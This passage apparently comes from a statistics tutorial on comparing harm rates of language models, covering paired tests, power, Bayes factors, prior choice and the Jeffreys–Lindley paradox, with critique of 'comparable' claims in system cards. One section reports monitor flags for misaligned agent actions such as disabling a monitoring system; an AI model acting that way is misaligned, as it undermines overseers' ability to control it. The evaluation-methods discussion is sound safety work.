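If the failures never coincide, pairing has no advantage over the two-sample test. If they mostly coincide, the same excess of 70 is easy to detect, because the evaluator is comparing 370 with 300. Evaluators who run paired evaluations should publish *b* and *c* as well as the two rates, because readers can't reproduce the p-value from the rates alone.

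Pairing may make little difference when failures are rare and partly random. OpenAI used a test that ignored the pairing when it checked how faithfully its simulated conversations reproduced real ones, and it noted that paired intervals did not seem to change the result meaningfully.

Sometimes the totals alone are enough to show that two models' rates differ significantly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which two models each took the final turn in 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. An automated monitor flagged serious misaligned actions, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These rates, 0.063% and 0.135%, are close to those in the invented example. If no task was flagged for both models, the exact McNemar p-value is about 0.0002, and any overlap would make it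 smaller. In a similar comparison on 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66, so the p-value is at most 0.027. However, tasks from the same project may resemble each other, and such clustering would raise both p-values.

### How many responses are enough

The Codex comparisons reached significance with about a twentieth of the sample in the invented example because the differences were much larger. The Codex reductions were 53% and 36%, while the rise in the invented example was 7%. An evaluator can calculate in advance the sample size needed to detect a given difference.

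The power of a test is the probability that it will reject the null hypothesis when the true difference has a stated size. For a two-sided one-sample test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent responses needed to detect a rise of *d* is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p_0(1-p_0)}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, in standard errors. The true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for 80% of samples to cross it. A two-sample test needs twice as many responses from each model as a one-sample test needs from its single model. Clustering multiplies the required number of responses by the design effect.

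| Relative rise over 0.1% | Fixed reference rate | Estimated reference rate, per model | Fixed rate, ten responses per prompt (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 million | 0.39 million | 0.73 million |
| 10% | 0.78 million | 1.57 million | 2.9 million |
| 1% | 78 million | 157 million | 290 million |

The square-root rule explains the jump between the last two rows.

In the example, a million responses give adequate power to detect a 10% rise, but the observed rise is 7%. If that were the true rise, the one-sample test would detect it only about 60% of the time. A second evaluator who repeated the exercise would then have about a 40% chance of getting a non-significant result, even if neither evaluator had made a mistake.

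Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. If the true excess were 3 per 100,000, a test on a million responses would detect it only about 16% of the time, because the observed excess must be at least 6.2 per 100,000 to count as a significant rise. Every evaluator who found a significant rise would therefore overstate the true one at least twofold. People who hear only about significant results will overestimate how much worse new models are.

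A less strict threshold raises the power but also causes more false alarms. In the example, moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the power against a true 7% rise from about 60% to about 71%. This can be reasonable in safety work, where missing a real increase may be worse than investigating a false one, provided that the evaluator chooses the threshold in advance.

### "Comparable" models in OpenAI's system cards

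OpenAI uses significance tests on both small and large samples. The small ones are its Production Benchmarks, sets of difficult conversations based on cases that earlier models handled badly. The score for each category is the share of responses that did not break the rules, so the harm rate on those prompts is one minus the score.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) puts an asterisk on any score that differs significantly from the previous model's according to an exact paired McNemar test. OpenAI calls the new model "comparable" to GPT-5.3 Instant in every category except gore and sexual content. It defines "comparable" as "not statistically significantly different". The extremism score has no asterisk, although it fell from 1.000 to 0.943.

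That fall looks large for a model described as comparable. The likely explanation is the size of the test set. Across OpenAI's cards from April to August 2026, the extremism scores take the values 1.000, 0.981, 0.962, 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906. These are exactly what one gets, after rounding, from zero to five failures in 53 items. The size of the set is an inference from this pattern, not a figure that OpenAI gives with the scores. If it is right, GPT-5.3 Instant failed on none of the items and GPT-5.5 Instant failed on three. Then *b* is 0, *c* is 3 and the p-value is

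$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.25$$

Even five new failures with no improvements would give a p-value of 0.0625. The new model would have had to fail on six items, lowering its score to 0.887, for the difference to be marked as significant. If the true harm rate on such prompts had risen from zero to 5.7%, a test on 53 items would detect the change only about 8% of the time. The rate would have to rise from zero to nearly 15% for an 80% chance of detection.

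In the invented data set, a rise of 0.007 percentage points is statistically significant. The fall in the extremism score is a rise of 5.7 percentage points in the harm rate, about 800 times as large, but it is not statistically significant. The two rises do not measure the same danger, because the prompts are of very different kinds. Still, a reader who took "significant" to mean "large" and "comparable" to mean "about the same" would wrongly conclude that the first rise was the larger one.

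Three failures on extremism could be chance, and the same model's score can also differ between cards. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 1.000 in May but 0.943 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August update. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 0.925 there, which reduces the gap between the two models from three items to one. OpenAI warns that changes in policies, graders and data sets make scores from different cards hard to compare. The evidence is too weak to show whether GPT-5.5 Instant was really worse on extremism, and the word "comparable" doesn't convey that.

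Other cards have the same problem. The table applies the inferred 53 items to four comparisons, including one from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). When each model failed some items, the p-value depends on how many items they both failed, so the table gives the smallest possible p-value.

| Previous model → new model | Extremism score | Failures in 53 (inferred) | Smallest possible p-value | OpenAI's overall description |
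|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking → GPT-5.5 | 1.000 → 0.925 | 0 → 4 | 0.125 | "on par" |
| GPT-5.3 Instant → GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.000 → 0.943 | 0 → 3 | 0.25 | "comparable" |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 0.925 → 0.962 | 4 → 2 | 0.5 | "similarly" |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June) → GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.943 → 0.906 | 3 → 5 | 0.5 | "comparably" |

Nothing in the table could have reached significance, whichever items the models failed on.

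OpenAI's system cards vary in how clearly they define their comparisons between models. In the May and August cards, OpenAI defined "comparable" and "comparably" as no statistically significant difference. In July, it wrote that the GPT-5.6 models perform "similarly" to earlier ones except on gore, and named no test for that table. In September, it described GPT-6 Astra as "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. It added that Astra's lower score for hateful content in image tests was not statistically significant, and said the same of GPT-6 Sol's lower score on extremism. "On par" means that two models are about equally safe, and a non-significant result from a small test set can't support that claim.

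OpenAI doesn't rely on these tables alone. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it also looked at self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance in online experiments, and saw no increase in undesirable responses. In August it reported a statistically significant deterioration on simulated self-harm conversations, where the score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, but again saw no increase in undesirable responses online. It said it would investigate the discrepancy.

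OpenAI's simulations of ordinary traffic are much better suited to finding small changes in rare harms. For the July card, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. It used a two-sided Fisher exact test with a threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. Two changes were significant. Sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed responses about mental health fell by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. But on the benchmark of difficult prompts, Sol's score for sexual content improved slightly, from 0.944 to 0.948.

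OpenAI reported the rates as well as the test result, and concluded that the rise in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk profile because the absolute rate remained low. Reporting the rates is far more informative than a label such as "similar" because readers can calculate the size of the rise. Based on the rounded figures, the rise is 20 per 100,000, nearly three times the excess in the invented data set. That is 200,000 extra responses in every billion before other safeguards act. Whether this is tolerable depends on a margin that the p-value cannot provide.

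### What the p-value supports

A p-value of 0.027 is evidence against the combination of exact equality and the test's other assumptions, so a careful evaluator checks for clustering and for an uncertain reference rate before attributing the result to the model.

The p-value also gives no indication of size on its own. The three results below all have a *z* of 2.21.

| Responses | Expected harmful responses | Observed harmful responses | Observed rate, per 100,000 |
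|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 17 | 170 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,070 | 107 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,700 | 100.7 |

The normal approximation is rough in the top row, where an exact calculation gives a p-value nearer 0.04. Still, the evidence against exact equality is about equally strong by this measure in all three cases, while the observed excess ranges from 70% to 0.7%. A developer would probably halt a release over the 70% excess if it proved real, and might well ignore the 0.7% excess.

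A large p-value needs similarly cautious interpretation. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) test whether a change to the prompt or the model shifts the meaning of whole responses. They sample responses before and after the change and compare how similar the responses are within and between the two sets. They then shuffle responses between the sets many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. They report the size of the difference with the p-value. When the test does not reject the null hypothesis, they conclude only that it found no detectable shift in meaning under the chosen measure of similarity, and they warn that the two distributions may still differ.

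An evaluator who counts harmful outputs can be just as specific. Instead of "comparable on extremism", the evaluator could write in a system card that "the old model had no failures and the new one had three in 53 prompts (p = 0.25); at least six new failures would have been needed for significance". For the invented data set, the evaluator could report a rate of 107 per 100,000 against a fixed reference rate of 100 per 100,000, with p = 0.027 for a million independent responses and a 60% chance of detecting a true excess of that size.

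## Running a Bayesian test and choosing its prior

A p-value of 0.027 means that the null hypothesis predicts the invented data rather badly, but other hypotheses may not predict them any better. The Bayes factor compares how well the null and an alternative predict the data. To calculate it, the evaluator must first choose a prior, which specifies how likely each harm rate is if the null is false. For these data, the Bayes factor leans toward equality under one reasonable prior and against it under another, and a carelessly chosen prior gives overwhelming support for equality.

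### The calculation, step by step

The first step is to find the probability of the observed count if the true rate equals the reference rate:

$$P(\text{data} \mid H_0) = \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}070}\, 0.001^{1{,}070}\; 0.999^{998{,}930} \approx 0.00111$$

That is about 1 in 900. It is low partly because a million responses can produce so many different counts. Even the most likely count, 1,000, has a probability of only about 1 in 79.

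The second step is to find the probability of the same count if the null is false, averaged over the prior. Suppose the evaluator claims to know nothing about the model and treats every harm rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under this uniform prior, every count from 0 to 1,000,000 has the same probability, 1 in 1,000,001.

Dividing the first probability by the second gives the Bayes factor:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{0.00111}{1/1{,}000{,}001} \approx 1{,}110$$

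With even prior odds, the posterior probability that the two rates are exactly equal is 1,110/1,111, or about 0.999. Equality is almost certain under the Bayesian test, even though the evaluator rejected it at the 5% level in the significance test.

### A formula for normal priors

Most evaluators would expect the new model's rate to be near the old one's. A normal prior centred on the reference rate can express this, with a standard deviation τ that reflects how far the rate typically moves. This prior also leads to a simple formula.

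If the null is true, the observed rate varies around *p*₀ with a standard deviation of *SE*₀. If the null is false, the observed rate differs from *p*₀ for two reasons: the true rate has moved, and sampling adds its own error. The variances of the two add up, so the observed rate has a variance of *SE*₀² + τ². The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two normal densities at the observed rate:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{SE_0}\exp\left(-\dfrac{z^2}{2}\right)}{\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{SE_0^2+\tau^2}}\exp\left(-\dfrac{(\hat p-p_0)^2}{2(SE_0^2+\tau^2)}\right)}$$

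Writing *r* for τ/*SE*₀, the prior's standard deviation divided by the standard error, this simplifies to

$$BF_{01} = \sqrt{1+r^2}\;\exp\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}\right)$$

Berger and Delampady give an equivalent formula. The square root is a penalty for spreading the prior over many rates, most of which fit the data badly, and it grows without limit as the prior widens. The exponential reflects how much better the alternative can fit the data. When *z* is 2.21, the exponential cannot fall below 0.086, so the test will always favour the null if the prior is wide enough.

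### Three priors, three verdicts

Suppose one evaluator expects the rate to move by about 50% of the reference rate and another expects about 10%. With a standard error of 3.16 per 100,000, the first evaluator's *r* is 15.8 and the second's is 3.16.

| Prior under the alternative | Middle 95% of the prior, per 100,000 | BF₀₁ | Probability of equality, from even odds | Estimated rate if the null is false, per 100,000 |
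|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 2,500 to 97,500 | 1,110 | 0.999 | 107.1 |
| Normal, standard deviation 50% of the reference | 2 to 198 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 107.0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10% of the reference | 80 to 120 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 106.4 |

The 50% prior gives an inconclusive result. The 10% prior gives odds of 2.8 to 1 against equality, which is still weak evidence. Kass and Raftery describe anything up to about 3.2 to 1 as "not worth more than a bare mention". In *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022), Robert objects to Jeffreys's older, similar scale because its labels don't account for the sample size or the prior. An evaluator can report the odds without a label.

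The formula is a good approximation here, since an exact binomial calculation raises the last two Bayes factors by only 2% to 3%. The 50% prior also gives about 2% of its probability to negative harm rates, which are impossible, and excluding them changes the result by about 2%.

Testing depends much more on the prior than estimation does, as the last column of the table shows. The three estimates of the new model's rate are within 1 per 100,000 of one another, because a million responses far outweigh any of these priors, but the Bayes factors differ by a factor of about 3,000. More data will not make the Bayes factors converge, because each prior's width still affects the Bayes factor after it has stopped affecting the estimate.

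Centring the prior on the reference rate treats rises and falls as equally likely. An evaluator concerned only with rises could use just the upper half of the normal curve. The Bayes factor then falls to 0.70 (1.4 to 1 against equality) for the 50% prior and 0.18 (5.5 to 1 against) for the 10% prior. Like a one-sided p-value, a one-sided prior is legitimate only if the evaluator chose the direction before seeing the counts.

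The formula works for clustered responses and for an estimated reference rate, provided that the evaluator calculates *z* and *r* with the correct standard error. When the reference rate is an estimate, the prior describes the difference between the two models' true rates.

| How the evaluator collected the data | *z* | BF₀₁, 50% prior | BF₀₁, 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent responses, fixed reference rate | 2.21 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
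| Independent responses, reference rate estimated from another million | 1.54 | 3.4 | 0.90 |
| Ten responses per prompt, fixed reference rate | 1.15 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Ten responses per prompt, reference rate estimated in the same way | 0.80 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

None of the results below the top row is meaningful evidence against equality. An evaluator who overlooked the clustering would report odds of 2.8 to 1 against equality under the 10% prior, although the data slightly favour equality once clustering is accounted for.

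### Why a wide prior favours the null

A uniform prior is unrealistic for a rare harm, though it may look like the most modest choice. It gives a 50% chance that the model responds harmfully to more than half of all prompts, and only a 1 in 500 chance that the rate is below 200 per 100,000. A developer preparing to release a model would not believe this about it. The test favors the null over the alternative mainly because the alternative puts nearly all of its prior probability on absurdly high rates.

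The evaluator can see the effect by lowering the highest rate that the uniform prior allows. The data stay the same throughout.

| Highest rate allowed | BF₀₁ | Probability of equality, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,110 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 111 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.92 |
| 0.2% | 2.2 | 0.69 |

Each time the prior's range shrinks tenfold, so does the Bayes factor. All four priors include every rate that is at all compatible with the data, so they differ only in how much probability they assign to incompatible rates. With the widest prior, the Bayes factor would fall to 1 at about 1,140 harmful responses, a count with a p-value of roughly 0.00001.

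The statistician M. S. Bartlett pointed out in 1957 that widening the prior can by itself push the result towards the null. Robert (2013) notes in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* that as the prior's standard deviation goes to infinity, so does the Bayes factor in favour of the null, whatever the observation. He doesn't find this paradoxical, because someone who is completely undecided about what the alternative predicts has no grounds for choosing the alternative over a hypothesis that makes a definite prediction.

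Berger and Delampady argue that when the null is a single value, no prior under the alternative, including a default one, can be called objective, and they call an infinitely wide prior "ridiculous". They still consider Jeffreys's default test satisfactory for users who must have an automatic test, and much better than using p-values automatically. For a normally distributed measurement, Jeffreys set the prior's width to the standard deviation of a single observation.

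This default works badly for rare harms. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a single zero-or-one label has a standard deviation of about 0.032, or 3,200 per 100,000. Under a normal prior of that width, a typical difference from the reference rate is about 32 times the reference rate itself, and the Bayes factor is 86 in favour of equality. Jeffreys preferred a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, which raises the Bayes factor to 108. An evaluator who relies on a software package should therefore check what its default prior means in harmful responses per 100,000.

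An evaluator can check any prior by simulating counts from it before looking at the data. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend such "prior predictive checks" and say that a uniform prior is often hard to defend. In the example, counts simulated from the uniform prior would average half a million harmful responses, and the evaluator would see at once that something was wrong.

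### Basing the prior on past releases

Past changes in harm rates between models are a better guide to the prior's width. Luettgau and colleagues suggest drawing on experience with models from the same family or developer. OpenAI's published comparisons, described earlier, provide five changes to try this with: rises of 24% and 40% in disallowed sexual content, a fall of about 40% in disallowed responses about mental health, and falls of 53% and 36% in the Codex flags for misaligned actions.

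For a prior centred on no change, the natural estimate of the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared change, which is about 40% here. With that standard deviation, the Bayes factor for the invented data is 1.1, so the data barely favour one hypothesis over the other.

The figure of 40% is probably too high. OpenAI singled out the larger rise in sexual content and the fall in mental-health responses because they were statistically significant, and the categories that barely moved are missing from the list. Each observed change also includes sampling error, which makes past changes look larger than they were. A developer with complete records could use every category from every release and subtract the sampling error:

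$$\hat\tau^2 = \text{average of } d_i^2 \; - \; \text{average of } s_i^2$$

where *d*ᵢ is an observed relative change and *s*ᵢ its standard error. If this gave 20%, the Bayes factor for the invented data would be 0.59, or 1.7 to 1 against equality.

The evaluator should choose past changes that resemble the present one. A minor update probably moves harm rates less than a new generation of models does, so pooling the two would make the prior too wide for the update. Five changes are too few to determine the prior's width, so the evaluator should report the Bayes factor for a range of widths. For the invented data, with independent responses and a fixed reference rate, the Bayes factor is 1 when the normal prior's standard deviation is about 36% of the reference rate. The data favour a difference if the prior is narrower than that and equality if it is wider. Readers can then use their own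 view of how much harm rates usually change to work out which hypothesis the data support.

Past changes can also inform the prior odds. The conventional even odds suit neither of the two situations that a developer commonly faces. Suppose a developer moves a model to a new serving system, and 19 out of 20 earlier migrations made no practical difference. With prior odds of 19 to 1 and the 50% prior for a faulty migration, the data raise the probability of equality only from 95% to 96%. If the developer has instead retrained the model and gives exact equality a prior probability of 1%, the same Bayes factor raises it only to 1.4%.

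### How strong the evidence against equality can be

An evaluator who wants to report a difference might search for the prior that makes the evidence look strongest. There is a limit to what such a search can achieve. The best possible alternative puts all its probability on the observed rate of 107 per 100,000, and the odds against equality are then

$$\exp\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\right) \approx 11.6 \text{ to } 1$$

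The exact binomial formula gives 11.0 to 1. Nobody could defend the prior that gives this figure, because the evaluator would have to look at the result to choose it. But the figure shows that the p-value of 0.027 can't mean odds of 36 to 1 against equality, as someone might think if they mistook the p-value for the probability that the null is true. Berger and Delampady credit Edwards, Lindman and Savage with first using such limits, in 1963, to show how far p-values and posterior probabilities differ.

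More reasonable priors have lower limits. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, propose a bound that requires only the p-value, *P*:

$$BF_{01} \geq -e\,P\ln P \qquad \text{for } P < 1/e$$

At *P* = 0.027 the right-hand side is 0.26, so the odds against equality are at most 3.8 to 1. The odds are at most about 2.5 to 1 at *P* = 0.05 and about 8 to 1 at *P* = 0.01. In tests on normal data, the bound agrees closely with the limit for all priors that are symmetric about the null value and have a single peak there.

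| Priors the evaluator may choose from | Strongest odds against equality | Lowest probability of equality, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Any prior at all | 11.6 to 1 | 0.08 |
| Any prior symmetric about the reference rate | 5.8 to 1 | 0.15 |
| Sellke–Bayarri–Berger bound | 3.8 to 1 | 0.21 |
| Normal priors centred on the reference rate | 3.2 to 1 | 0.24 |

Among normal priors of this kind, one with a standard deviation of about 6% of the reference rate gives the strongest evidence against equality, at 3.2 to 1. The 10% prior is already close to that maximum, at 2.8 to 1.

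Sellke and colleagues also give the argument in terms of frequencies, for readers who distrust prior probabilities. They imagine a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. Among the trials with a p-value very close to 0.05, at least 23% involve a drug with a negligible effect, and typically close to 50% do. For a p-value near 0.01, the minimum is 7% and the typical share is about 15%. The shares near 0.05 are so high because a trial of a drug that works well usually gives a far smaller p-value, so values near 0.05 are not much more common when a drug works than when it doesn't.

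If a developer tests many small changes to its serving system and half of them have no effect on the harm rate, at least 15% of the results with p-values near 0.027 would come from changes that did nothing. This is because a two-sided p-value of that size favours the alternative by at most 5.8 to 1.

These limits are biased against the null by design, since they are calculated using whichever alternative fits the data best. Sellke and colleagues therefore prefer an actual Bayes factor whenever the evaluator can specify the alternative, and recommend their bound mainly for cases where no alternative is available. There is no corresponding limit on the evidence for the null. An evaluator who wants to report equality can make the evidence for it look as strong as desired by widening the prior, so an outside reviewer should be especially suspicious of a large Bayes factor for the null when the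 prior's width isn't justified.

### Bayesian models of LLM evaluations

The Bayesian methods below for evaluating language models estimate harm rates or scores, but none gives exact equality a positive prior probability, so they don't test a sharp null.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, extend a 2025 workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues. They send each prompt to a model many times and estimate a separate rate for it. The prior for each prompt is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities between 0 and 1. If *y* of *m* responses show the behaviour in question, the updated distribution for that prompt's rate is

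$$\text{Beta}(\alpha + y,\; \beta + m - y)$$

where α and β describe the prior. The evaluator can then combine the distributions for all the prompts into whatever summary the decision needs, such as the average rate or the rate for the worst prompt.

A model with a good average refusal rate can still do very badly on its worst prompt. Kher and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The model almost always refused most of them, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. When the researchers compared two models on 80 general prompts, one model was reliably better on 23 prompts and the other on about 20, although each was preferred about half the time on average. A test of whether two average rates are equal would miss such differences.

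Giving each prompt its own prior can badly distort the overall rate when harm is rare. If a prompt has a uniform prior and its only response is harmless, its estimated harm rate is still one third. Applied to a million prompts with one response each, this method would put the harm rate in the invented data at about 33%.

A milder version of the distortion appears in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), which ran each test 25 times on two small models. In a test of whether the models invent names of JavaScript packages, one model's observed rate was 4%, but using a separate uniform prior for each prompt gave an estimate of 7%, with an interval from 6% to 9%.

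Their own model clusters similar prompts and assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same rate of harmful outputs. It measures similarity from the prompts' text and estimates the number of clusters from the data. They found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same were true of the million responses in the invented data, *z* would fall from 2.21 to between 0.94 and 1.94, and the result would no longer be significant. But their test sets consist of attacks built around known weaknesses, so ordinary traffic may contain less repetition. The model also gives every cluster equal weight, however many prompts it contains. On ordinary traffic this would change the meaning of the harm rate, because a common type of request would count no more than a rare one.

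HiBayES, a framework from Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is hierarchical, with levels for individual prompts, the subject areas they belong to, and so on. The analyst uses the data to estimate how much the groups differ, instead of fixing a separate prior for each one. Estimates for groups with few responses then draw on data from the other groups, which helps prevent the distortion that separate uniform priors cause.

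Luettgau and colleagues used HiBayES to estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They estimated 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%).

Luettgau and colleagues also use these intervals to judge whether two models perform equally well. They conclude that the models differ if the intervals don't overlap, and that the models are equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. They treat partial overlap as inconclusive. They present this method as an advantage over significance tests, which can't support the null hypothesis.

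The last part of this rule is unsafe because an interval can be wide for lack of data. Suppose the old model's reference rate came from only 10,000 responses, ten of them harmful. Its interval would run from roughly 50 to 175 per 100,000. A new model with 1,500 harmful responses in a million would have an interval from about 143 to 158 per 100,000, which is inside the old model's. Under the rule, the two models would count as equivalent even though the observed rate had risen by 50%. In the original example, with a million responses from each model, the intervals run from 94 to 106 and from 101 to 113, so the result under the rule is correctly inconclusive.

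Other work also aims mainly at estimation. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends using related mixed models and stating whether the goal is to estimate performance on a fixed set of questions or on all questions of that kind. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the statistics tool evalstats, uses non-Bayesian methods and leaves a Bayesian version to future work.

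An evaluator who has already fitted a Bayesian model can often get a test of the sharp null from it with little extra work. The Savage–Dickey ratio gives the Bayes factor as the density of the updated distribution at the reference rate, divided by the density of the prior there:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{\pi(p_0 \mid \text{data})}{\pi(p_0)}$$

With the 10% prior, the density at 100 per 100,000 is 0.040 before the data and 0.014 after. The ratio of the posterior density to the prior density is again 0.36.

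A prior that is harmless for estimation can make the Bayes factor misleading, because the factor's denominator depends on the prior. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues gave the overall average a normal prior on the log-odds scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This prior is sensible for test scores because it puts most of the probability between 12% and 88%, but a harm rate of 0.1% is almost seven standard deviations below its mean. Someone who reused it for the invented data would still estimate the harm rate at about 107 per 100,000, but would get a Bayes factor of tens of billions to one in favour of exact equality.

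## Why the p-value and the Bayes factor can disagree

For the million responses in the invented data set, the p-value is 0.027 and the Bayes factor under the 50% prior is 1.4. An analyst using the p-value rejects exact equality, while one using the Bayes factor finds that the data very slightly favour it. The gap is small at this sample size, but if the sample grows while the p-value stays the same, the Bayes factor favours equality more and more strongly, without limit. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

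### The same p-value from larger and larger samples

The table shows five hypothetical evaluations of different sizes, each with independent responses, a fixed reference rate of 100 per 100,000 and a p-value of 0.027. The last two columns give the Bayes factor under normal priors with standard deviations of 50% and 10% of the reference rate.

| Responses | Harmful responses | Observed excess, per 100,000 | BF₀₁, 50% prior | BF₀₁, 10% prior |
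|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 122 | 22 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,070 | 7 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,221 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 0.89 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,700 | 0.7 | 14 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,002,214 | 0.2 | 43 | 8.6 |

Under the 50% prior, the evidence goes from 2:1 against equality to 43:1 in favour of it. The same reversal happens under the 10% prior, but only after 10 million responses.

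A p-value of 0.027 always means that the observed rate is 2.21 standard errors from the reference rate. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so the observed rate's excess over the reference rate at this p-value shrinks too, from 22% of the reference rate to 0.2%.

The null hypothesis predicts this shrinking excess better as the sample grows, because observed rates cluster more tightly around 100 per 100,000 if that is exactly the true rate. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that the observed rate falls in a band 0.1 per 100,000 wide around the actual result rises from 0.11% with a million responses to 1.1% with 100 million.

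Under the alternative, the chance of a result in the same narrow band is 0.08% with either a million or 100 million responses. It stays the same because, under the 50% prior, the true rate could be almost anywhere between 2 and 198, a spread far wider than the sampling error. Dividing the null's chance by the alternative's gives 1.4 with a million responses and 14 with 100 million.

When the prior is much wider than the standard error, the formula for normal priors reduces to

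$$BF_{01} \approx \frac{\tau}{SE_0}\,\exp\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\right)$$

With the p-value fixed, the exponential stays at 0.086, but the fraction in front of it grows with the square root of the sample size. Ten times as many responses therefore multiply the Bayes factor by about 3.2. The p-value does not reflect this increase because it is calculated under the null alone and does not measure how well the alternative predicted the result.

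### From Jeffreys to Lindley

The paradox is named after Lindley because of a 1957 article, but Jeffreys had described it more than twenty years earlier. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) traces it through 16 articles and two books that Jeffreys published between 1935 and 1957. He objected to the custom of calling a difference significant once it reached some fixed multiple of its standard error. In 1936 he published a table of the multiples at which his own test favored "no effect" and "some effect" equally. The multiple rose from 1.36 for 10 observations to 2.04 for 100 and 3.33 for 100,000.

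He explained the rise by coincidence. If a quantity could lie anywhere in a wide range, it would be a "remarkable coincidence" for it to lie very close to zero, but if it is exactly zero, we would expect an estimate close to zero. The same reasoning applies to the invented evaluation with 100 million responses. Under the 50% prior, the true rate has only about a 1.6% chance of being within 1 per 100,000 of the reference rate, yet the observed rate, 100.7 per 100,000, is that close.

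Jeffreys knew of one real case in which the conflict mattered. Astronomers' measurement of a slow movement in the orbit of Venus, based on 12,319 observations, differed from the prediction of Einstein's theory of gravity by 3.5 standard errors. The p-value was 0.0004, but by Jeffreys's test the data favoured the theory by about 6 to 1. The astronomer Arthur Eddington also dismissed the discrepancy, because it was only one of 15 such quantities. When Jeffreys wrote to Fisher about the case in 1937, Fisher was inclined to accept Eddington's judgement, but added that even after allowing for the 15 quantities, the probability was 0.006, which was small enough to claim significance. Jeffreys replied that the two of them would disagree only very rarely.

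Jeffreys described this disagreement in *Theory of Probability* in 1939 but played down its practical importance. Lindley stressed its importance, using an example in which, say, half of the prior probability is on the null value, the rest is spread evenly over an interval around it, and the observed mean is just significant at the 5% level. With a large enough sample, the posterior probability of the null then exceeds 95%. Lindley concluded that the same significance level does not indicate the same degree of doubt in a small sample and a large one.

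*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wijayatunga, 2025) cites a 2019 article by Daniel Berrar and Werner Dubitzky that uses the paradox to argue against significance tests for comparing machine-learning systems. The paradox gives only limited support for ruling out these tests. It shows that a p-value is a poor measure of evidence when the reader ignores the sample size, but a Bayes factor with a carelessly chosen prior can be just as misleading.

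### When the true difference stays the same

The five evaluations in the table are separate, not stages of one growing evaluation. Robert points out that a constant *z* is unrealistic as data accumulate. If the null is true, *z* varies from sample to sample like a standard normal variable, so the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the null is false, *z* grows without limit.

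Suppose the new model's true rate is 107 per 100,000. The next table shows the results if the observed rate stays at that value, although in practice *z* would vary by about 1 in either direction.

| Responses | *z* | P-value | BF₀₁, 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.21 | 0.027 | 1.4 |
| 2,000,000 | 3.13 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| 3,000,000 | 3.84 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
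| 10,000,000 | 7.00 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻⁹ |

The disagreement occurs only in the second row and is gone by 2 million responses. At 10 million, even the uniform prior from 0 to 1, which favoured equality by 1,110 to 1 at a million responses, gives odds of about 670,000 to 1 against equality. Every other prior used so far gives longer odds against it. An evaluator who gets conflicting results at a million responses should therefore collect more data if possible, because a real rise of 7% would soon be obvious under either test.

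Evidence for equality builds up much more slowly than evidence against it. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) explains that, for priors that give positive density to the null value, evidence for a true null typically grows only with the square root of the sample size, while evidence against the null grows exponentially when there is a fixed difference. If the observed rate were exactly 100 per 100,000, the Bayes factor in favor of equality under the 50% prior would be 16 at a million responses and only 50 at 10 million.

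### How often the tests conflict

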